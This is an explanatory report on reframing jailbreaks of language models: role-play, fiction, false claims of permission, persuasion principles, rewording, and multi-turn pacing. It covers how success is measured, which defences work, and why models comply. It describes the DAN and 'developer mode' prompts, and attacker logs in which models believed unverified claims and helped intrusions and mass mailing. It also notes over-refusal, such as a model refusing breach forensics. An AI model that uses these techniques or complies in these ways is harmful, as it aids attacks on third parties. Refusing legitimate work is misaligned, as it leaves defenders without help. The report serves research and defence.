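# Reframing jailbreaks of large language models: how they work, how they are measured and which defences reduce them

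## What is a reframing jailbreak, and what does it get past?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train these models to withhold some content, such as working instructions for weapons or malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or built it to withhold. A reframing jailbreak does this by changing how a request is presented while trying to keep its goal the same. The user gives the model a role, sets the request in a story, claims a respectable purpose, or rewords the request.

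Presentation matters because the subject of a request seldom determines whether a model should answer it. Much sensitive knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives the example of scanning software for security flaws, which defenders do to fix them and attackers may do before breaking in. If a developer blocked the whole subject, the model could not help defenders. The model therefore has to distinguish these cases largely from the request itself, which the user writes.

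### Learning to follow instructions, then to refuse

After its main training phase, a language model can continue text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do the latter with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked competing answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, GPT-3 produced answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) pushed GPT-3 towards answers that scored well. The contractors preferred the output of a small model trained this way to that of an ordinary GPT-3 more than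 100 times its size. The first step, instruction fine-tuning, is now standard in many language-model projects, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

None of this taught the model to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they mostly followed the user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and they left refusal for later work. Developers then added refusal to models that had already learned to follow instructions.

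Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and takes place after the main phase of training. OpenAI described one version in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company collected prompts that asked for harmful content and used GPT-4 to grade each answer against a written rubric, which separated clean refusals from evasive ones, and safe answers from disallowed ones. Training then rewarded the model for refusing the harmful prompts. It also rewarded the model for answering harmless ones, because models that learn to refuse tend to refuse too much. An early GPT-4, for example, declined to help someone find cheap cigarettes. Declining or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal, and every defence against jailbreaks risks causing it. The finished GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI acknowledged that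 jailbreaks still worked and concluded that it also had to monitor for abuse.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training teaches a model to sort requests by the intent their wording implies, with too little attention to what a harmful answer would contain. They gave an example of two questions about pyrotechnics that sought exactly the same information. One read like an engineering exercise, while the other stated the aim first and more bluntly. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the engineering version in full and refused the blunter one. Only the wording differed, so the pair isolates the fault, but a single chosen pair cannot show how often it occurs.

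OpenAI responded by grading the answer instead. Its method, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion, scores each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplies the two scores to set the reward, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Other researchers have moved in a similar direction, although *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, still describes training models to refuse as the most common approach.

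### Wrappers and rewrites

Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant built never to reveal the recipe for the house cake. When a customer asks for the recipe, the assistant politely refuses. The customer can reframe the question in two ways.

In the first, the customer uses a wrapper, which is a role, story or set of instructions placed around a request without changing its words. For example, the customer might ask the assistant to play a retired baker reminiscing with an apprentice, who asks for the recipe in the customer's original words. Anyone who reads the whole message can still find the forbidden question in it.

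In the second, the customer asks a new question: what would a person need to buy, in what amounts, and what should they do with it to have the same cake at home by evening? He no longer uses the word "recipe" or hints that the bakery guards it. Rewording the request itself like this is called a rewrite, and the pyrotechnics questions differed in the same way.

People combine the two freely, for example by putting a rewritten request inside a story. They are still worth distinguishing because they can fail differently. A wrapper always keeps the original request, but a rewrite may lose the original goal, which is called meaning drift. For example, a customer who softens the question too much will end up with general advice on sponge cakes.

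It counts as a loss because these attacks are targeted, meaning the attacker chooses the harmful goal beforehand. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) built this into their definition in *Jailbroken*. The attacker takes a prompt P that a model should refuse and submits a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds only if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic response to P. If the bakery's assistant swears at the customer or gives out the recipe for a different cake, something has gone wrong, but the attack has failed. Much public alarm about chatbots concerns bad output of any kind, which is an easier standard for an attacker to meet.

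### The layers of a deployed system

The model's own refusals are only the first obstacle to a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its Astra model, lists refusals learned in training, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic lists similar safeguards for its Fable 5 model, plus controls on who gets access.

A safety classifier is a separate model, or a detector reading the main model's internal states, that flags harmful inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation, each detecting one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its reply, or stop the reply. With Fable 5, a blocked request goes to an older model and the user receives a notice, according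 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Account monitoring is slower and covers more activity. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries together, which can expose misuse that looks harmless in any single message. The company warns users who break its rules and closes accounts in severe cases. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more kinds of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

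Reframing works better against some of these layers than others. A classifier that reads the input receives the same altered words as the model, so one disguise may mislead both. A classifier that reads the output is harder to mislead this way, because the answer looks much the same whatever story led up to it, unless the attacker has also arranged for the answer to be disguised. Monitoring can detect repeated attempts, since someone who tries thirty framings of one question leaves thirty messages on the account.

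Anyone who claims to have jailbroken a model therefore needs to specify whether they mean the model alone or the whole system that a customer uses. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. The company did the same with their successors, as its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains. The same prompt could thus succeed against one product and fail against the other.

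### Other attacks that reframing is easily confused with

In a reframing jailbreak, the user is the attacker and types the request directly. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. *SoK* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a review that tries to standardise the field's vocabulary, calls this indirect injection. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses "prompt injection" for a user's own command to ignore earlier instructions, which this report counts as part of a wrapper.

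Machine-optimised suffixes are strings of text, usually gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker finds with a search program and adds to the end of a request. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, chooses the string using a model's internal gradients (measures of how each small change to the input shifts the output). This requires full access to at least one model, but Peng, Chen and colleagues note in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) that the suffixes can also work on closed models whose internals the attacker never saw. Researchers were already optimising prompts by gradient in 2020.

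Encodings hide the request in a cipher, in Morse code or in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The model can decode the message, which a person couldn't read at a glance. Wei and colleagues class both ciphers and the use of synonyms for sensitive words as obfuscation. Here, replacing a word with a synonym counts as rewriting, because any reader can understand the synonym without a key.

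Harmful fine-tuning changes the model rather than the request. Someone with permission to train the model gives it new examples, which weaken its refusals. Peng and colleagues cite work in which even harmless examples had this effect.

Reframing requires far less of the attacker. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker who had only a chat window and could not see the model's weights or training data, change the developer's standing instructions, or edit earlier messages. The method also needs no special text. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, classified 43 published jailbreak methods and marked 35 as using natural language. A program wrote many of those prompts, but a person could have typed them.

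Reframing jailbreaks can work in ordinary language because developers want their models to respond to roles, stories and stated purposes. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts used for their reward model, the largest category, at 45.6%, was generating new text, such as a short story about a bear at the beach. Shen and colleagues mapped jailbreak prompts by meaning and found most of them close to ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character. A developer cannot refuse all role-play without taking away something many users want.

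### From "DAN" to systematic study

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon began trading ways around its refusals on Reddit and Discord. The most famous was a prompt that instructed ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "do anything now", and repeatedly stated that DAN had no rules to follow. The prompt was a pure wrapper, meaning users could put any question after it, so thousands of people used the same text.

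From 15,140 prompts that users shared between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues picked out 1,405 jailbreak prompts and grouped them by similarity of wording. The earliest prompt in the original DAN group dated from 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. The group stopped spreading after October 2023, which the researchers tentatively attributed to OpenAI's repeated patching. By then, successors had appeared that claimed special privileges such as a "developer mode" or told the model to make up an answer if it had none. These averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for the original group.

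Most of this was amateur work. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 79% did so only once, and 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a user study in which 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote their own jailbreak prompts.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the collected prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues then changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, which raised the success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. The update evidently blocked particular texts much better than it blocked the approach behind them.

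Academic work then grew quickly. Wei and colleagues had already proposed in July 2023 that jailbreaks result from how developers train models and are not just isolated bugs. By October 2025, Hong and colleagues had assembled a dataset of 445,752 distinct jailbreak examples, more than 300 times the size of the 2023 collection. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to human testers trying to break it, while refusing fewer harmless requests. But Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks.

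### Attack success rate

Nearly all of this research reports its results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets an answer judged harmful. If a tester tries an attack on 200 such requests and 50 of the answers are judged harmful, the ASR is 25%.

To measure attack success rate (ASR), Shen and colleagues took 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy restricted, wrote 30 questions for each, and combined every question with each of 55 jailbreak prompts. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 trials per model. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. A general description without the specific steps the question asked for counted as a failure. On the 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average ASR across the 55 prompts was 0.685, and the most successful prompt reached 0.998.

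The researchers also asked every question plainly, with no jailbreak prompt. Dolly, an early open model with little safety training, answered 85.7% of the plain questions, so a high ASR on Dolly would be almost no evidence that the attack works. In some categories, the jailbreak prompts did worse than asking directly. For example, GPT-3.5 readily drafted political campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when a jailbreak prompt had it play a character with no interest in writing them.

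An ASR also depends on what the tester counts as a success. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, and deliberately did not check whether on-topic responses were accurate or good. A vague but on-topic reply could therefore count as a success in their experiment and a failure in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

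## What kinds of reframing have been studied, and how well do they work?

Reframing jailbreaks fall into families according to which cue in a request they change. A customer who wants the bakery assistant's secret cake recipe could change who is speaking, by asking the assistant to play a retired baker, or whether the matter is real, by asking for a chapter of a novel in which a chef dictates the recipe. He could change who is asking and why, by claiming to own the bakery, or apply social pressure, by saying that every other bakery has already shared its recipe with him. He could also change the wording, by asking how people baked the cake last century, or the pace, by asking about the flour in one message and the oven in the next.

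Attackers often combine these families of reframing, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. The categories are still useful because each family imitates a different kind of ordinary use. As with role-play, blocking any of them outright would also block honest users.

### Roles and stories

Language learners and trainee doctors practise through role-play with models, and novelists ask models for scenes about crimes. Attackers use both role-play and fiction to jailbreak models. In role-play, the attacker gives the model a character who would supposedly answer, as the DAN prompt did. In fiction, the attacker presents the harmful content as part of an invented world. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that an invented setting creates ambiguity about whether the model's refusal rules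 still apply.

Some content becomes harmless inside a story, since a murder in a novel kills nobody, but instructions work wherever they appear. If a chef in a novel dictates a real recipe, any reader can bake the cake. A model therefore has to judge what the scene would contain, not just whether it is fiction.

In 2023, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues automated the writing of personas in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They reported that these personas got GPT-4 to give harmful answers 42.5% of the time.

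### Claims of permission

Whether a security task is legitimate often depends on whether the system's owner has consented, and a chat model usually has only the user's word for that. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Testers need much of the same help as criminal attackers.

Refusing all such work can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, attackers breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*.

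Talos, Cisco's security-intelligence group, has also studied what attackers type. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave logs of the user's prompts on the machines where they run. Some hackers accidentally exposed their logs online, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported. Talos collected these logs and published its analysis, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, in August 2026.

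Most of the time, the attacker simply said he was allowed to do what he was asking for, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encodings or tricks. One of the most common claims was that the attacker owned the target equipment. Other attackers called their work a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems built for the purpose. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described his work as a contest, although the targets appeared to be live services, including surveillance-camera platforms.

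Some attackers saved the claim so that it carried over to every later session. A Russian-speaking fraudster wrote into his assistant's memory that he was a penetration tester and that all his targets had prior approval, so he didn't have to argue the point again.

In one case, the logs include the argument an operator used to persuade the model. He was building a system to send mail to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that many recipients had never signed up with his company and that the messages implied they had. He replied that they were his former users. The model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. It also gave an explanation the operator hadn't offered for why the data files carried other companies' names.

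Models did not always comply. One would not run an exploit against a working website without written authorisation. Another refused to look for weaknesses in an app, and the operator switched to a model without such restrictions. In one operator's logs, the model refused some attacks, but in other conversations password guessing and attempts to get past a firewall followed a brief claim to own the site.

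Logs like these are good evidence of what real attackers do. Laboratory studies tend to test the methods that researchers find interesting, which are not necessarily the ones criminals use. The logs also show that an unsupported claim is sometimes enough for a jailbreak to work.

The logs cannot show how often the claim is enough. Cisco Talos give neither the number of conversations collected nor the share of requests that models refused, so readers cannot calculate an ASR. The sample also includes only people who left their logs exposed, and more careful attackers may work differently. Finally, the report does not compare these requests with the same requests made without the claim. Some of the models might have helped anyway, just as Dolly answered most harmful questions when Shen and colleagues asked them plainly.

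Intent is also uncertain, and Talos acknowledge that they often could not tell a genuine tester from an impostor. One set of files described a real private bug bounty, listed which systems were in and out of bounds, and led to more than 40 recorded findings. The model cooperated throughout, and the researchers judged that the user was probably legitimate, but someone lying about the bounty could have written the same prompts.

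### Social pressure

People praise a chatbot, mention a deadline or say that a colleague recommended it without meaning to manipulate it. Psychologists have long known that such remarks make people more likely to agree to a request. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, sorted them into seven principles of persuasion and joined a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School to test whether they also work on language models.

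Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, first tested whether seven principles of persuasion made GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, more likely to comply with two requests it often refused: to insult the user, and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each request and principle, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran each of the 28 resulting prompts 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in total. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

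The average rise was smaller but still large, at 28 percentage points, when the team added three more insults and two more drugs. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, the model was already complying or refusing almost every time, which left little room for change.

In the main experiment, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (May 2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. They dropped the insult request and asked only how to make six regulated substances from US government lists, including a steroid, an opioid and a stimulant. They ran each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied 35.3% of the time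 without persuasion and 51.3% with it.

The table gives compliance without and then with each principle, rounded to whole percentages.

| Principle | What the user adds | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Lidocaine, GPT-4o mini | Six substances, three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's backing | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | A milder request first | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
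| Liking | Praise | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | A favour | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | Little time left | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | News that others do it | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |
| All | | 28 → 67 | 39 → 77 | 35 → 51 |

In the main experiment, compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant, so the effect is not limited to one company's models. It can also be large in individual cases. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger made the request and 66% of the time when the user's sister did.

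All seven lidocaine controls asked for the same information, but compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the supposedly neutral text around the question. Incidental wording could therefore matter more than most of the principles did. This is a good reason not to rank the principles by these results, and Meincke and colleagues warn against doing so.

The 51.3% figure is also not the chance that a persuasive user will get dangerous chemistry from a chatbot. The researchers tried out many substances and chose from those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This made any effect easier to detect but left out the requests that models refuse most firmly. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the figure also includes partial answers, in which the model named chemicals but withheld key details such as quantities or temperatures.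 Shen and colleagues' stricter rule would probably have counted many of those as failures.

Newer models seem harder to persuade. Persuasion raised compliance by 16 percentage points in 2026, compared with about 39 in the first experiment. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the earlier model was weaker and that the insult was an easier request. The insult can't explain much of the difference, because compliance with the lidocaine request alone rose by 38 points in the first experiment. But the substances and the grading changed along with the models, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

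The models' written reasoning offers more direct evidence. It sometimes described the tactic, such as the user's attempt to flatter the model. The researchers told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when this happened, and that they had to make their cues less obvious to get an effect. They also found that citing a survey of people made a model more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AIs did not.

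### Wording and register

A historian might ask a question in the past tense, a poet in verse, a chemist in technical terms and a teenager in slang. A model that accepted only one of these styles would be useless to most of them.

Two results made this family well known. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) put harmful requests into the past tense, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o from 1% to 88% with up to 20 attempts per request. Bisconti and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse, which raised the average ASR across 25 models from 8% to 43%.

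Those two rates are not comparable because an attacker who may try 20 rewordings needs only one to work, whereas each poem was tried only once. The effect of verse in 2025 also varied widely between developers. The ASR rose by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models but by 3 for Anthropic's.

Real attackers also reword their requests. Cisco Talos examined Hephaestus, a toolkit that breaks into networks without human supervision. Its operators used neutral verbs instead of openly hostile ones in their instructions to the model, and Talos found almost no refusals. Rewording by hand takes effort, but systems such as THREAT now automate it.

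### Pace

Conversations normally develop in steps, as when a student asks a basic question and then a harder one, or a programmer builds software piece by piece. An attacker can likewise approach a harmful goal through steps that each look acceptable. In a short version of this, based on the commitment principle, the user gets help with a milder request before making the real one. This produced the largest rise in the main Wharton experiment, from 47% to 83%.

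In the Cisco Talos logs, attackers split risky work across several sessions and files. The Hephaestus operators went further and divided each break-in among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow tasks. No agent's instructions contained the whole objective, so a safeguard that checked one request at a time would have been applied to only a small and fairly innocent part of the attack.

A gradual approach can also delay a model's recognition of the harm. One man in the logs said he wanted to test his home network's protection against floods of traffic. The model asked about his targets and then wrote the software. His later questions suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, presumably other people's. The model then objected repeatedly, but he already had a working tool.

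Researchers have turned this approach into repeatable methods, including Crescendo and Chain of Attack, which lead a model towards the harmful request over several turns. Both scored at or near zero in nearly every category on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, according to *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026). These results are evidence against only those two methods, which served as baselines for a newer multi-turn attack that did much better. Tests of current products are also relevant to how well multi-turn attacks still work.

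### Fixed prompts and tailored ones

The families describe what an attacker changes, but success also depends on whether the attacker reuses one text for every request or writes a new one each time. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), tested this difference by comparing 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions spread evenly over 16 categories of forbidden use. Five of the attacks needed deeper access to a model than an ordinary user has, so the team ran them only on the five open models it hosted itself.

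Three of the attacks were handmade wrappers, the three most popular on a website that collected jailbreaks. One was a persona prompt called AIM, which had an average ASR of 0.62 and succeeded almost every time on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The other two were "developer mode" prompts, which averaged 0.43 each.

However, plain questions with no attack already scored 0.42, much of it from mild categories. The models answered 94% of plain questions about disclosure issues, such as passing off AI output as human work, but only 3% of those about illegal activities. The average for illegal activities across all 17 attacks was 0.42. The overall averages therefore obscure the large effect that jailbreaks had on requests the models would otherwise refuse.

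On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the hand-made prompts had an ASR between 0.00 and 0.02, lower than the 0.39 for plain questions. Chu and colleagues think these models had learned to reject the wrappers themselves, so that adding one made them refuse questions they would otherwise have answered.

Prompt-Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta that checks incoming prompts, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of all three hand-made prompts to 0.00. The researchers therefore concluded that such attacks often succeed but are easy to mitigate. The prompts are long, distinctive and much alike, so a classifier that has been trained on a few can recognise the rest.

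Tailored attacks were harder to stop. In PAIR, one model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. TAP does the same but tries several revisions at once and drops the weak ones. PAIR and TAP averaged 0.64 and 0.65, about the same as AIM, but they still scored 0.56 and 0.59 with Prompt-Guard in place, and 0.16 and 0.19 with all eight of the study's defences running together. DrAttack, which substitutes harmless-looking synonyms, scored 0.36 against all eight. These prompts vary from one request to the next and read more like ordinary text.

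The comparison used two measures of defence, and both count the attacks that get through. A filter that blocked every message would have scored perfectly on both, so the results do not show how often the defences would refuse harmless requests.

A year later, the gap between fixed and tailored prompts had grown. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models judged the answer harmful. The six fixed templates included a DAN-style role, a frame that presented the request as an encyclopedia article, and several encodings. The persuasion attack made one attempt per request, rewording it with techniques such as appeals to authority, roles and hypothetical cases.

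| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates had almost stopped working. Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers in 46,956 attempts. Even if the DAN-style role had produced all 80, its success rate would have been about 1%.

Persuasion succeeded far less often in Franco's tests than in the Wharton experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Meincke and colleagues selected borderline chemistry questions, counted partial answers and used each company's smaller models. Franco used thousands of requests across ten categories of harm and a stricter standard for success. The Wharton figures are better evidence that social cues affect a model's decision, while Franco's better indicate how often a single persuasive prompt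 succeeds against a leading model.

Newer models have generally become more resistant. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that when 11 jailbreak methods were re-tested on 12 Llama and GPT models, success rates were lower on the more recent models within a family. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models couldn't follow the more complicated prompts and gave useless answers.

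Fable 5.1 is an exception to the trend. It was the newest of the three models Franco tested and the most vulnerable to persuasion. Part of the gap may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1. He trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the persuasion and TAP prompts, but the gap remains among the persuasion prompts that got a reply, where the ASR was 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1.

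The new model's weak points were requests with a plausible professional reason, such as a researcher studying coercion or a compliance team modelling fraud. Persuasion and TAP together succeeded 45.6% of the time on psychological manipulation. People in those jobs do ask such questions, and a model cannot verify a user's job any more than it can verify who owns a server.

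## Why does a model answer a reframed request it can recognise as harmful?

A model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly, then answer the same request when it is set inside a story. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the request as harmful, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and many later studies start from them. Neither is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular attacks.

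### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to predict likely text, to do what users ask and to decline harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible. According to the idea of competing objectives, a jailbreak makes them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or by writing something very unlikely in the context.

Part of this conflict comes from the training formula. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, the formula also penalised the model for moving too far from its original predictions. Wei and colleagues argue that this kind of training always involves a trade-off between safety and the model's other objectives, and that making the model larger won't remove it.

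If they are right, an attacker doesn't need to hide the harmful request, and the result should depend on how strongly the surrounding instructions discourage a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests. One of their attacks told GPT-4 to open its reply in an eager tone, since a refusal rarely follows an eager opening in ordinary text. This succeeded on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the researchers asked for a neutral greeting instead. Another attack set rules against the usual wording of a refusal and succeeded on 25%. When they reversed the rules, it never succeeded. These are differences of only five and eight requests, but both are in the predicted direction.

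Role-play fits this explanation well, because a persona is a set of instructions and a model stays in character by following them. The persona prompt AIM succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. Another popular persona never worked on GPT-4 when the user typed it, but it worked 53% of the time in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The requests and the persona were identical, so the difference probably came from the greater weight GPT-4 gives to instructions there.

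However, AIM never worked on Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from the same period that had also learned to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had specifically trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. The training seems to have been crude, since Claude also refused a harmless question inside the same personas. The Llama 3 models that rejected well-known wrappers outright behaved similarly.

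The conflict can also work against role-play. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, hypothesised that safety training makes it harder for models to play villains convincingly, and built a benchmark to test this. A novelist who asks for a murderer and gets an implausibly polite one may be seeing the same conflict, with safety training overriding the role.

### Refusal training that covers too little

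Mismatched generalisation arises because refusal training uses far fewer examples than the main phase of training, in which a model reads an enormous variety of text and learns to understand requests in many forms. A user can therefore write a harmful request in a form that the model understands but that refusal training never covered, and the model answers it as it would any other question.

If this explanation is right, an attack should work only on models that can understand it. Wei and colleagues found this pattern with requests encoded in Base64. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read them, and gave harmful answers to 3%. Wei and colleagues concluded that each new ability adds to what refusal training has to cover.

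Wei and colleagues list replacing a sensitive word with a synonym as a less exotic example of mismatched generalisation. The past-tense attack that worked so well on GPT-4o seems to be another. A question in the past tense gives the model no character to play and no rule against refusing, so competing objectives explains little of the attack's success. If most of the examples in refusal training were about the present, a gap in coverage would easily explain the result.

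Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's refusal training covered a particular wording, because companies don't publish the training data. A researcher who sees an unusual wording succeed therefore tends to infer that the training missed it, but almost any successful attack could be explained that way afterwards. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they had only indirect confirmation of both their hypotheses, because they couldn't examine how GPT-4 and Claude were made. A better test, which researchers have tried, is to add the missing examples to the training data and see whether the attack stops working.

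The coverage of safety training helps explain why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 respond differently to role-play. A persona pushes both models to comply, but apparently only Claude had been trained much to resist it. That training didn't carry over to other attacks. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tried still worked on Claude.

Combinations of simple attacks were particularly effective, and the best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. Both explanations could account for this, since combining attacks adds more competing instructions and moves the prompt further from anything in refusal training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) favours the second explanation, and hypothesises that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them.

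### Accepting the innocent reading

Under both explanations, the model should have refused. A third possibility is that the reframed request is ambiguous and the model accepts its innocent reading. If a customer asks the bakery's assistant how people baked its famous cake a century ago, he might want the secret recipe, or he might be writing a local history. If most people who send that message are historians, answering is a reasonable choice, even if this customer wanted the recipe.

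Researchers often attribute such cases to competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classifies claims that a request is for research or education this way because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. But a stated purpose is also evidence about the user. In the logs that Cisco Talos collected, a model objected to a mass mailing until the operator said that the recipients were his former users. If true, this would have answered much of the objection. The model may therefore have complied because it treated his claim as true, without any conflict between its objectives.

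The fix depends on the cause. A developer could give safety more weight if the goals conflict, or add examples if the training has gaps. Neither would help much with a message that honest and dishonest users would write in the same words.

Prompts and answers alone can't show which explanation is right, because the model answers in all three cases. The explanations do suggest different internal states before the answer. If objectives compete, those states should represent the request as harmful, even though the model goes on to answer. If the model interprets the request as innocent, they should represent little harm. Mismatched generalisation allows for either, since unfamiliar wording could prevent the model from detecting the harm or fail to trigger a refusal. Researchers can look for these differences in open models, whose internal states they can read.

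### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it revises in a series of layers. To find how a model represents a property such as harmfulness, researchers can run it on many harmful and harmless prompts, average the hidden states for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a direction, is a pattern of numbers that distinguishes the two groups. Researchers can then measure how strongly the pattern is present in a new prompt's hidden states, or add it to the hidden states and see how the model's behaviour changes.

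Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method to find what they called the refusal direction. They found one in each of 13 open chat models, according to the summary in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones, so the direction influences refusal rather than just accompanying it.

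Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for what it did, but warned that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". If the model used the same signal for harm and refusal, a jailbreak that suppressed that signal would work by stopping the model from recognising the harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that whether a model refuses a request does not always match whether it recognises the request as harmful. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the whole input, which also includes the markers that chat software adds to show that the message has ended.

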